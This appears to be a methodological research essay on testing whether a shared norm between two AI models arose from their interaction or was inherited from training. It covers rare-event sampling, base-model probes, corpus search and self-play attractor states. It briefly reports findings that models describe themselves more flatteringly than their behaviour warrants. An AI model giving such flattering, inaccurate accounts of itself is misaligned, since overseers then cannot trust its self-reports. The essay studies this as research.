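Real runs don't show how A would respond to everything B could do, because A sees only what B tends to do. Bin Tareaf ran into this problem with the ultimatum game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in one version the responder got 40. This version was meant to test whether models would reject any offer below 40, since rejecting now earned them more, or only offers below about a third, as people usually do. Only offers between 30 and 40 could distinguish the two, but the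 same model also made the offers, and in seven of nine models the responder never received one in that range.

Replacing the proposer with a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 solved the problem. One model set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. Another accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. A schedule for A could likewise include a partner that yields four days in a row, one that never yields, and one that yields only when the hours are worth little.

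The number of possible histories soon becomes too large to test in full. With five remembered rounds, two names allow 1,365 histories and ten names allow about ten billion. A conversation allows an unlimited number. In these larger cases, an experimenter can only test a sample and should report how it was chosen.

Small changes in wording or role can also have large effects. When copies of one model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in Bin Tareaf's study, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut cooperation in Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. Describing the agents' persona in a table instead of a sentence stopped Phi-3 from forming conventions, which it had done in 90% of runs. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that it was self-interested took it from never forming a convention to always forming one. These models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may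 be less sensitive to such changes. Still, a rule that never appears under one set of instructions may appear when those instructions are reworded.

For A and B, that means rewording the instructions in several ways and assigning roles the models might take up in conversation, such as a junior colleague, an impatient colleague or a mediator. If A, in the role of mediator, proposes the yielding rule in 40 runs out of 100, it had a latent disposition to propose it. Like the other prompts, the role descriptions must not mention turns or past concessions.

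### Asking the model about itself

Asking A what it would do would take much less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well this works on nine behavioural evaluations. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. When models predicted their own rates from only a description of the situation, the average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24.

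Even that small success did not come from self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour slightly better than its own answers did, and frontier models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones did. Naming the model as the subject did consistently make the answers more flattering.

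Other comparisons also found that models' self-ratings did not match their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that human raters could see stable differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' own ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the raters' judgments. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, for several traits, higher self-ratings went with lower behavioural scores.

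A model's answer to a question about how it would act may differ from how it acts in the situation itself. The same weights produce both responses, but the contexts differ, and nothing guarantees that the responses agree. A model trained on a lot of text about how AI assistants behave can answer the question fluently from that text alone.

A's denial that it would ever follow the yielding rule is weak evidence. Asking whether A approves of the rule is no better, because the question states the rule. An open question is more useful: "You and a colleague keep claiming the same hours. How would you settle it?" If A describes the yielding rule in 30 answers out of 100, it can come up with the rule without B, although this doesn't show that A would follow it. The experimenter should put such questions to fresh copies of A, so that the answers don't enter the context of the runs under study.

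### How many samples an absence needs

Suppose A never produces the rule in any solo sample. How rare must the rule then be? Let $p$ be the probability that one sample shows it. If the samples are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them lack it is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still reasonably compatible with zero cases, at the usual 95% level, is the one that would produce zero cases only 5% of the time:

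$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It works well for samples larger than about 30. Zero cases in 300 samples means the rate is probably below 1%.

That sounds low, but a long interaction offers many opportunities. If a model has probability $q$ of proposing the rule on any one turn, the probability of at least one proposal in $T$ turns is one minus the probability of none:

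$$1-(1-q)^T$$

If a model working alone proposes the rule with probability $q = 0.005$ per turn, the chance that the rule appears at least once in $T = 200$ turns is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. We would therefore expect it in about 19 of 30 runs even if the partner had no influence. One appearance is often enough to establish the rule, because the proposal stays in the context and the partner may accept it. Yet at the same rate, 300 solo samples would contain no case of the rule 22% of the time. Finding no cases in 300 samples also doesn't exclude a rate of 1%, at which the chance of an appearance in 200 turns is 87%.

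The sample size follows from combining the two formulas. To keep the chance of a spontaneous appearance in $T$ turns below $\alpha$, the rate per turn has to be below roughly $\alpha/T$, and showing this takes

$$n \approx \frac{3T}{\alpha}$$

samples without a single case. For 200 turns and a 5% chance, that is about 12,000 samples for each model. The experimenter could instead do 60 complete solo runs of 200 turns each, with a scripted partner, and count runs. Zero cases in 60 runs also gives a limit of 5%. The number of turns is the same, but this version does not assume that every turn is independent and equally likely to produce the rule.

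That assumption is usually false. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each prompt $x_i$ its own elicitation probability $p_i$, the share of outputs from that prompt that show the behaviour. The chance of at least one case across $n$ prompts is then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A few prompts that are unusually likely to produce the behaviour often account for much of this chance. In the earlier example, A proposed the yielding rule in 60 of 100 restarts from B's complaint. Twelve thousand samples of A on a quiet first day would never reveal that. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate of a rare behaviour depends on both the model and the set of prompts.

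Testing for grade two of novelty requires a different allocation of samples, because the test is whether any single context makes the rule likely, say with a probability of at least $\theta = 0.2$. In such a context, the chance of seeing no cases in 14 samples is at most about 4% ($0.8^{14} \approx 0.044$). At 14 samples per context, the same 12,000 samples could cover more than 850 contexts. Spreading them widely is better for finding a latent disposition, while sampling repeatedly from the contexts that actually occur is better for ruling out a rare accident.

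When the behaviour is very rare, even this becomes impractical, as *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes. Eshra and colleagues instead search in stages. They find prompts that produce a mild form of a behaviour, look among similar prompts for a stronger form, and multiply the proportions that pass each stage. They used this method to study excessively long and repetitive answers, which are easy to score by degree. For the yielding rule, someone would have to invent a scale, perhaps running from any mention of past concessions to a full statement of the rule.

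All these figures also assume that the experimenter recognises the rule when it appears. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of medical treatments, recommends asking of any zero count how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long. A model that judges transcripts may miss the yielding rule when A phrases it as "I'll owe you one". If the judge catches only half of the cases, 300 samples with none detected give an upper limit of 2% on the rate, not 1%. The experimenter can estimate the judge's hit rate beforehand with a test set that includes transcripts containing the rule in many different wordings.

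## Base models and training data as sources of the norm

A and B may have learned the yielding rule from the same source even if neither follows it when tested alone, in thousands of samples with varied histories. Their developers trained them towards different values, but both started from base models trained on much of the same public text, in which people often let a colleague go first and expect the favour back. Later training may have hidden this habit by rewarding equal splits in A and attention to urgency in B. If an unusual conversation brought the habit out again, the rule would look new although both models had inherited it.

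Models with a common source can agree without any contact. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from human coordination experiments. When the instructions asked for a choice without mentioning a partner, seven open-weight models from three developers agreed with one another more often than people did. Models of the same family agreed even more often. Shared pretraining text would explain this, but models of the same family also share a design and much of their later training.

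Models can also share a tendency that does not show in their behaviour. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds. When they answered without reasoning first, Llama-3-8B defected almost every time and Llama-3-70B always cooperated. A model computes its answer in a series of layers, and the researchers translated the state after each layer into a provisional probability of cooperating. In the smaller model, this probability rose to 0.95 near the end, and the last layer cut it to 0.39. In the larger one, the last layer left it at 0.82. The two models therefore had a similar internal tendency despite behaving in opposite ways, although a tendency that the last layer overrides is not yet a disposition to act.

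Two papers give some reason to expect such remnants of pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that assistants tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining when they are trained further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) relates this tendency to the amount of text used, which is far larger in pretraining than in alignment training. But these results provide little evidence about how talking to B would affect A, because a conversation, unlike further training, does not change a model's weights.

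### Recall or emergence

The main dispute about whether norms are inherited from training data concerns the conventions that formed in the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argued that the agents might be reproducing material about such games from their training data, which would produce the same transcripts as developing a new convention.

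To test whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg described it to 14 models, ten times each, in the original study's words. They asked whether the game resembled any known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and the researchers checked the scores by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. The models did worst at predicting how the game would converge, though many got that right too.

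The original study tried to prevent recall by rewriting the instructions and replacing the letters with random strings. Neither change hides the structure of the game, and Bin Tareaf agrees that the existing safeguards do not answer the critique. But the answers to the three questions don't show that recall drove the agents' choices. The first question asks for a theory, which prompts the model to find one. A chess player can name an opening and still choose the next move by looking at the board. Models' descriptions of themselves are also poor guides to what they do.

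Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code limits an agent to the last name that matched, which would make repetition trivial. The original measurements count against this as a full explanation. Llama-3.1 agents still chose M in 0.3% of cases after a single match on Q, so M was available even though the model almost never chose it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models had not recognised the experiment they were in. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the opponent was a single player or a population, and every answer was a single player. Most papers on the naming game are about large populations, so a model reciting them should have answered "a population". And if every pair kept the first letter it agreed on, different pairs would keep different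 letters and the group would never agree.

This makes it unlikely that the agents were following a script for the whole group. They could still have been applying a remembered two-player rule at every meeting. That rule would not fully explain their agreement, because "repeat what worked" does not cover what to do after a mismatch. If both players then adopt the other's letter, as Llama-3.1 agents nearly always did after one failed round, they swap letters and fail again. Agreement has to come from how the models respond to longer histories, which none of the three questions covered. This part of the reply does not help with A and B, because they are the only two players.

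The reply is more convincing about the payoffs, which are the same whichever letter wins. A model could have read every paper on coordination games and expect a convention to form without having learned whether to prefer Q or M, just as a traveller can know that everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road without knowing which side. But the equal payoffs rule out only one source of the convention's content. Training can also leave a model with a bias toward certain letters that has nothing to do with game theory.

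This defence fails for the yielding rule. Writing about people who share things describes the rules they settle on, and taking turns is among the most common. A model that recalled such writing would recall the content of the rule as well as the practice of settling on one.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also pointed out that outcomes vary with the model and the history. Small groups of agents that always played the other letter could overturn an established convention, and Llama-3.1 groups that started with everyone on Q moved to M without outside pressure. Keeping an established convention is the best move, and models give that answer when asked, so these agents can't simply have been following a remembered strategy. The differences between models are much weaker evidence, because they would also appear if each model had inherited its letter preferences from its own training.

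The reply concedes only that, in informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. The worry about recall therefore varies by game and is greatest where there is a famous result to reproduce.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but doubt that this is practical without control over the training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) offers a partial substitute by comparing the textbook version of a psychological experiment with a version that has the same structure but invented content. If behaviour changes when only the content does, the model was probably responding to something familiar in the wording. For example, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the larger models no longer always cooperated when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and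 "Defect". If behaviour stays the same, the result is ambiguous, since the model may have recognised the structure or worked out what to do.

### Putting the task to a base model

If the yielding rule came from pretraining, the base models behind A and B should show it. A base model only continues text, so if the experimenter asks how it would share a computing budget, it may well write more interview questions instead of answering. The experimenter has to write a document whose continuation would show whether the model follows the rule.

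Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this for games. Their prompt gave the rules and the moves so far, and ended with an unfinished data record in which the next word had to be a decision. They then read the probability of each possible decision directly from the model. For A and B, the document could be a log of six days that ends with "Day 7, first claim:". If A yielded on day six, the measure is

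$$\hat p = \frac{P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{log})}{P(\text{“A”} \mid \text{log}) + P(\text{“B”} \mid \text{log})}$$

A value well above one half suggests the yielding rule if it falls equally far below one half when the experimenter swaps the roles. As with assistants, the six days must not already follow the rule.

If the model gives "A" and "B" a combined probability of 2%, their ratio means very little, but the division hides this. Shapira and colleagues dropped any pair of models in which either one put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted decisions. Base models failed this test badly when the prompts were in ordinary prose, so an experimenter who tried only prose might wrongly conclude that a base model lacked the rule.

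A single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a one-word choice, so only free-text proposals need sampling. For these, the experimenter can end the document just after B's complaint and have the base model write A's next message many times, using the same sample sizes as in the solo tests. To be comparable, the base model and the assistant need the same histories and the same number of samples. Each should also do the task both with and without markers for each speaker's turn, because assistants normally receive text with these markers and base models do not.

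Shapira and colleagues used this method to compare 120 base models with the assistants made from them. They measured how well each predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, buying from a seller who might be lying, or playing repeated matrix games. The base model's predictions correlated better with the human choices in 213 comparisons, and the assistant's did in 22. The base models kept an advantage of about five to one whether both versions received plain text or both received the chat format.

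The result reversed in simpler situations. Assistants did better on games that people played only once, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment pulls predictions towards how people ought to act, and away from reciprocity, retaliation and other responses to what has already happened. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that human-like behaviour declined across model families and sizes, and declined more in newer models.

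The yielding rule consists of reciprocity, so base models are a sensible place to look for it. But these comparisons measured how well models predict human choices, and a model that predicts retaliation well may not retaliate itself. The base models' advantage also appeared only once there was a history of interaction, which gives little support to the idea that a long interaction brings inherited habits back. If it did, assistants should have become more like their base models as the history grew, and the gap between them in predicting human choices should have narrowed.

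### What the base model showed in the naming game

Flint Ashery and colleagues report that their results also hold in models without fine-tuning. Their evidence is limited to the probabilities of one model, Llama-3.1-70B before fine-tuning, in the first three rounds of the two-name game. They did not run a group of base models. The base model already slightly favoured Q over M, so they searched for a pair of random six-character strings between which it was almost neutral. It chose one of these strings (B in the original table) with probability 0.506 when it had no history, and 0.630 on average across the four possible one-round histories.

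So, as they say, a bias that appears only after some history is already present before fine-tuning. Their tables also let us compare how the two versions react to success and failure, which they do not do. The figures below are averages over the two names.

| Llama-3.1-70B | Repeats its choice after a match | Repeats its choice after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Base model | 57.8% | 56.4% |

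Unlike the fine-tuned model, the base model hardly distinguishes success from failure. On these figures, the base model supplied a bias towards one name, but the habit that lets a convention form came mostly from later training. If that habit had come directly from papers about coordination games in the pretraining text, the base model would probably show it too.

The comparison is confounded because the two versions chose between different names, the base model ran in a compressed form, and the instructions were written for an assistant. A base model might repeat successful choices reliably if given the same history in a document that suited it.

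One remedy for this last problem is to give every model the same practice first. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on two standard tests. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on a test of general knowledge and 19 points higher on school mathematics. Fine-tuning all the models on the same practice material shrank both differences to about half a point. Apparently, the newer models had just practiced that kind of task more. After the fine-tuning, abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models were also visible in much smaller ones.

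An experimenter could likewise fine-tune both base models, and both assistants, on the same few thousand logs of shared resources before comparing them. If a difference disappears, it probably came from unequal familiarity with the format. The logs must not contain turn-taking or debts, or the fine-tuning would teach the rule. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the models being compared are not quite the ones that interacted.

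### Whether later training creates behaviour or amplifies it

If the yielding rule is rare in both base models, later training could have introduced it into A and B separately, unless such training only makes existing behaviour more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews the evidence on reinforcement learning, which is mixed. Given enough attempts, base models often solve the same problems as their trained versions, which suggests that training makes existing behaviour more likely. But in another experiment, models that could already apply each of two functions learned through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other.

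Qu argues that the answer depends on the base model, particularly on how often it already produces a complete solution and whether it has the separate skills. In tests on three small models, some could carry out every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start improving. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold in an artificial world. Below a certain expected number of successes, training only sharpened what the model already did, while above it the model discovered a new action and generalised it.

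Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that training can add abilities. They gave a model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that it had failed on every attempt before, and failed every attempt at one that it had previously solved. This net gain is small, and the model may already have had a low chance of solving some of the five. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt fails 64 times in a row about 27% of the time, and Qu notes that no finite number of samples can distinguish a very small probability from zero. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had also already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what its base model could do.

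Other work suggests that much of what assistants do is already present in base models in a less accessible form. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how long a program has to be to get strong performance out of a model, and found that post-training makes the necessary program much shorter. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two base models on software repair. The models could already perform several parts of the workflow, but they did so less consistently than assistants do and often failed to finish.

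One short prompt is therefore not a fair test of whether a base model has the yielding rule. The experimenter should also try longer documents with worked examples of other rules, and should test separately whether the model keeps track of who gave way and whether it treats giving way as a favor to be returned. If both base models do these two things but neither combines them, the models share only the parts of the rule.

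Intermediate versions of a model, if developers have released them, can show at what stage a rule faded. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through post-training. The first stage, which trains on example answers, generally set their values, and later training on preferences rarely changed them. If A's base model yields and the version after the first stage does not, that stage probably hid the rule.

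Finding the rule in both base models would undermine any claim that A and B had invented it between them, and would show the experimenter which contexts to try on A and B next. It would not by itself settle whether the rule reaches grade two of novelty, because grade two concerns what A and B do, and their weights differ from those of the base models.

### Searching the training text

If the training corpus is open, researchers can search it for the rule. Searching for the rule's exact words would miss most cases, because the same rule can be written as "you went first yesterday, so it's my turn" or "whoever concedes gains priority in the following period", which have almost no words in common.

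Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's published training data for passages that matched test questions in meaning. They used another model to turn each passage and question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings. A language model then judged the closest matches, and the researchers checked 190 items by hand. They found at least one equivalent passage for every problem in one programming test and for 76% of the problems in another, even though Olmo's developers had filtered the data for copies in the standard way.

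These figures are minimums because the search covered all the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the pretraining data. Such equivalents can also affect behaviour. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test, its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. However, reworded versions hardly helped on a test of logic puzzles.

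Changing the names in a game therefore does little to rule out recall, because the corpus may already contain a passage with the same structure and different names. To search for the yielding rule, a researcher would write it in a dozen settings (flatmates and a shower, two departments and a printer) and look for close matches to each, and would almost certainly find some. The search is more informative for an unusual rule, such as giving first claim to whichever model wrote the shorter message. If a thorough search of both corpora found no match for that rule, recall would be an unlikely explanation. Searching 1% of the text would not be enough. A match would show only that the model could have learned the rule from those passages. To test whether it did, someone would have to train a model without them.

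### Reading what fine-tuning added

A rule can also enter two assistants through fine-tuning, for instance if both developers used similar examples of fair colleagues. When the weights of both versions of a model are available, it is sometimes possible to read what fine-tuning added from the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran base and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

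$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of }\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$ in a middle layer. The researchers translated this difference into words and also added it to the model's activations as it wrote. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, and adding the difference turned answers to unrelated requests into recipes. An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

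If the difference between A and its base model produced words such as "turn", "owe" and "fair", fine-tuning would be a likely source of the yielding rule. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the rule came from somewhere else. The method worked on 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Commercial assistants are trained on many subjects, so a single rule about sharing would be much harder to see. The method also reveals subject matter more readily than rules, so "whoever yields today goes first tomorrow" would probably look much like "always take turns".

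Almost none of these checks is possible with closed models. If a company offers only the finished assistant, outsiders can't give the task to its base model, search its training text or compare its activations. They also can't establish how much training text A and B share. They can still run behavioural tests, such as rewriting the task with invented content, which can show that a rule depends on familiar wording but not where the rule came from. An experimenter who wants to trace a rule should therefore run the same task on a pair of open models such as Olmo 3. If that pair also arrives at the yielding rule, and both base models show it, common inheritance becomes the likelier explanation for the closed pair too, though nobody outside the companies could confirm it.

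## What a model does when paired with a copy of itself

A model may never follow the yielding rule in solo tests and still arrive at it in conversation with any partner. A partner objects, asks for reasons and repeats itself, and solo tests with invented histories reproduce only some of this. If A reaches the rule when talking to a copy of itself, it did not need B to get there.

Self-play tests whether model A would produce the norm without model B. The two copies of A have the same weights but separate instructions, so one can do A's job and the other B's. This still counts as testing A without B because a single model could write both sides, as *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* showed.

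### Moral judgments alone and in groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, measured how much a model's moral judgments change when it talks to copies of itself. Six models each first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment.

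The groups accepted harm more readily. Across all dilemmas, the shift was 0.31 on the logit scale (the logarithm of the odds), so the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.4 times as high in a group as alone. For personal dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five, the shift was 0.594, or 1.8 times the odds. If a model working alone had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more, that shift would raise the chance to about 44%. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch with the same result, did not change significantly. All six models shifted, but GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

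When paired with copies of themselves, these models accept harm that they don't accept alone. An experimenter who tested two different models from this group alone, and then together, would probably have seen the same shift, but combining different models would not have created it.

Human groups shift in the same direction, so the models could have inherited the tendency from human writing. But earlier research attributed the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences, whereas Keshmirian and colleagues found that the models became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between people.

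The groups also wrote more than the solo models did, so longer deliberation could explain part of the shift. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games, separates the effect of discussion from that of longer deliberation in Werewolves, a game in which villagers try to vote out the werewolves hidden among them. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96% of games with discussion, 30% without it, and 22% when each player reasoned privately instead of speaking, so the benefit came from what other players said. This may not carry over to moral dilemmas, because one villager in Werewolves has secret information to share and copies discussing a dilemma do not. For A, it would be safer to include a solo condition with as many turns of private reasoning as the pair has turns of conversation.

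### Where long conversations end up

Conversations between copies can also end far from where they began. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests done before release, describes conversations between two copies that started from prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached spiritual themes, often with strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 sampled transcripts, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

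Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in Asterisk, the researcher who set up such conversations recalled that basically all of them followed the same sequence.

The length of the conversation seems to matter. When the copies could end the conversation at any point, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual talk. Claude can also reach the same state without being paired with a copy. In audits that gave it a specific task or role, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

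A conversation can develop at length even when one partner contributes almost nothing. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes conversations in which a user repeatedly wrote only "hi". According to the card, the model was confused for about seven turns, then began to entertain itself with stories, fun facts or newsletters, which became more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. If A proposed the yielding rule to a partner B that contributed this little, B would deserve almost no credit for the rule.

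Other developers' models settle into different patterns. In early 2026, researchers had copies of models from several developers talk to each other for 30 turns, using five opening prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 drifted into designing systems and writing code. When told to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject but came to analyse it like engineers. One mixed pair, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a five-clause covenant to honour it. The covenant looks like a norm, but we can't tell from one conversation whether two Groks or two Claudes would have written something similar.

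The same tests covered OLMo, an open model, at several stages of training. One version, partway through training on example answers, ended every conversation by repeating the same two messages word for word. Versions from early in reinforcement learning discussed physics and gene editing, and four of five conversations with a later version ended in serene, zen-like exchanges. The researchers wanted to know whether long conversations return a model to the behaviour of its base model. The results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation, because later training changed where the conversations ended, though the evidence is thin, with five conversations per version.

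Successive Claude models also differ. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in the Mythos Preview system card, gives approximate figures from 200 conversations for each of seven models. Opus 4.1 reached the bliss state in 32% of conversations, but no model from version 4.5 onwards did. Most conversations between copies of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 dwindled to single emoji. For Mythos Preview, 55% of conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to stop.

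Such figures depend on how researchers classify a conversation. The summary gives consciousness as the main topic in about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, although the earlier system card reported that nearly all of them turned to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists no section on self-interactions. In any case, an experimenter would need to run self-play on the exact versions of A and B, since a result for last year's version may not hold for the current one.

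None of these patterns is a joint norm, because nothing suggests that either copy expected the other to follow the pattern or would have objected if it hadn't. But self-play can produce conventions, since the groups that settled on one letter in the naming game were made up entirely of copies.

### Small biases that accumulate

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that these end states come from slight biases that accumulate as each message builds on the last. The essay compares this to asking ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce the result, hundreds of times over. Each version differs slightly from the one before, and if the differences tend in one direction, the people in the image end up as caricatures. Similarly, Claude might have a slight bias towards spiritual subjects that is too weak to affect an answer about flatworm genetics but grows as the messages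 accumulate.

A simple equation shows what this explanation requires. Let $x_t$ be how far a conversation has moved towards a subject after $t$ turns. Each turn keeps a fraction $k$ of the earlier movement and adds a small bias $b$:

$$x_{t+1} = k\,x_t + b$$

Starting from zero, this gives

$$x_t = b\,\frac{1-k^t}{1-k}$$

If $b = 0.01$, on a scale where 1 means the conversation is about nothing else, the movement never exceeds 0.02 when $k = 0.5$. When $k = 0.99$, it reaches 0.07 after 7 turns and 0.26 after 30, and eventually approaches 1. The same bias can therefore be invisible or dominant, depending on whether something, such as a task or a user with other concerns, keeps pulling the conversation back. This would fit Anthropic's finding that copies able to stop early rarely reached the spiritual stage.

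The essay calls its explanation "just a theory", and it is easy to fit to any result afterwards by assuming a different initial bias for each Claude model that ends up somewhere different. A proper test would measure the bias in single messages and then predict the end state, which the essay does not do. Flint and colleagues did something similar for naming games, where some groups settled on the opposite of the model's first preference. The tendency that grew in those groups must have been a response to certain histories, which an experimenter looking only for a slight initial bias would miss.

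Either process could give A the yielding rule without B. A might mention past concessions slightly more often than it needs to, and a copy of A might respond to each mention with another, until both were keeping track of who had conceded.

### The full set of conditions

The experimenter should therefore run A alone, B alone, A with A, B with B, and A with B in both speaking orders. A further condition pairs A with a copy of A that has instructions to act like B. All of them should use the same budget, number of days, memory limit and description of the partner. Each comparison can remove a different explanation of the rule:

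| Comparison | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|
| A with B, against A alone and B alone | One model follows the rule without a partner |
| A with B, against A with A and B with B | Conversation brings out the rule in one of the models, even with a copy |
| A speaking first, against B speaking first | The rule depends on which model opens the conversation |
| A with B, against A with a copy of A acting like B | A needs a partner that behaves like B, but not B itself |

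The self-play runs also give a baseline for measuring how far a mixed pair has moved. This matters because some models pull their partners towards their own self-play patterns much more strongly than others, as Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*.

The last comparison, the imitation control, is the hardest to set up. Telling the copy to "act like B" is useless if A has no information about B. The instructions have to describe how B behaves in its solo runs, where it gives all ten hours to the more urgent task, rarely gives way on the first day, and complains after several concessions. They can include a few of B's own messages as examples. Like the solo prompts, the instructions and examples must not mention turns or debts.

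The experimenter also needs to check that the imitation is accurate. If B complains after three concessions in 40 of 100 restarts, the imitator should complain about as often in the same position. If the imitator never complains, a failure to reach the rule with it would be little evidence about B. An imitator could also be more stubborn than B because it treats a description of B's habits as an order. Reversing the control, so that B faces a copy of itself that acts like A, would show whether the result depends on which model does the imitating.

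### The budget example with invented numbers

Suppose the experimenter does 100 runs of each pairing and counts those that end with the yielding rule as a joint norm. In the mixed pair, A speaks first in half of the runs. Two invented sets of results have the same rate for the mixed pair but support different conclusions:

| Pairing | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 65% | 3% |
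| B with B | 5% | 4% |
| A with B | 70% | 70% |

In the first set, A reaches the rule with a copy of itself almost as often as with B. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so B may have added nothing. In that case, the rule comes from A and from conversation, even if A rarely shows it alone. B could still have made a difference that these rates don't measure, for example if the rule formed on day four with B but only on day nine with a copy of A.

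In the second set, neither model often reaches the rule with a copy. One could still suspect that each model occasionally introduces it by accident and that the partner simply agrees. Let $a$ be the chance that A introduces the rule at some point in a run, and $b$ the chance that B does, whoever the partner is. In self-play, two copies have that chance, so

$$1-(1-a)^2 = 0.03 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-b)^2 = 0.04$$

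If the accidents are independent, the mixed pair should reach the rule at the rate

$$1-(1-a)(1-b) = 1-\sqrt{0.97 \times 0.96} \approx 0.035$$

That is three or four runs in 100, but the experimenter observed 70. Independent accidents cannot plausibly explain the difference, so something in how A and B respond to each other must have raised the rate.

If A reaches the rule in 66 of 100 runs with a copy of itself imitating B, then A needs a partner that argues for urgency, but that partner can be a copy of A. If A reaches the rule in only 6 runs, and the imitation was accurate, B probably contributes something that the description of B left out. Speaking order might matter too. A rate of 70% could be an average of 90% when A opens and 50% when B does, in which case the experimenter should examine A's first message.

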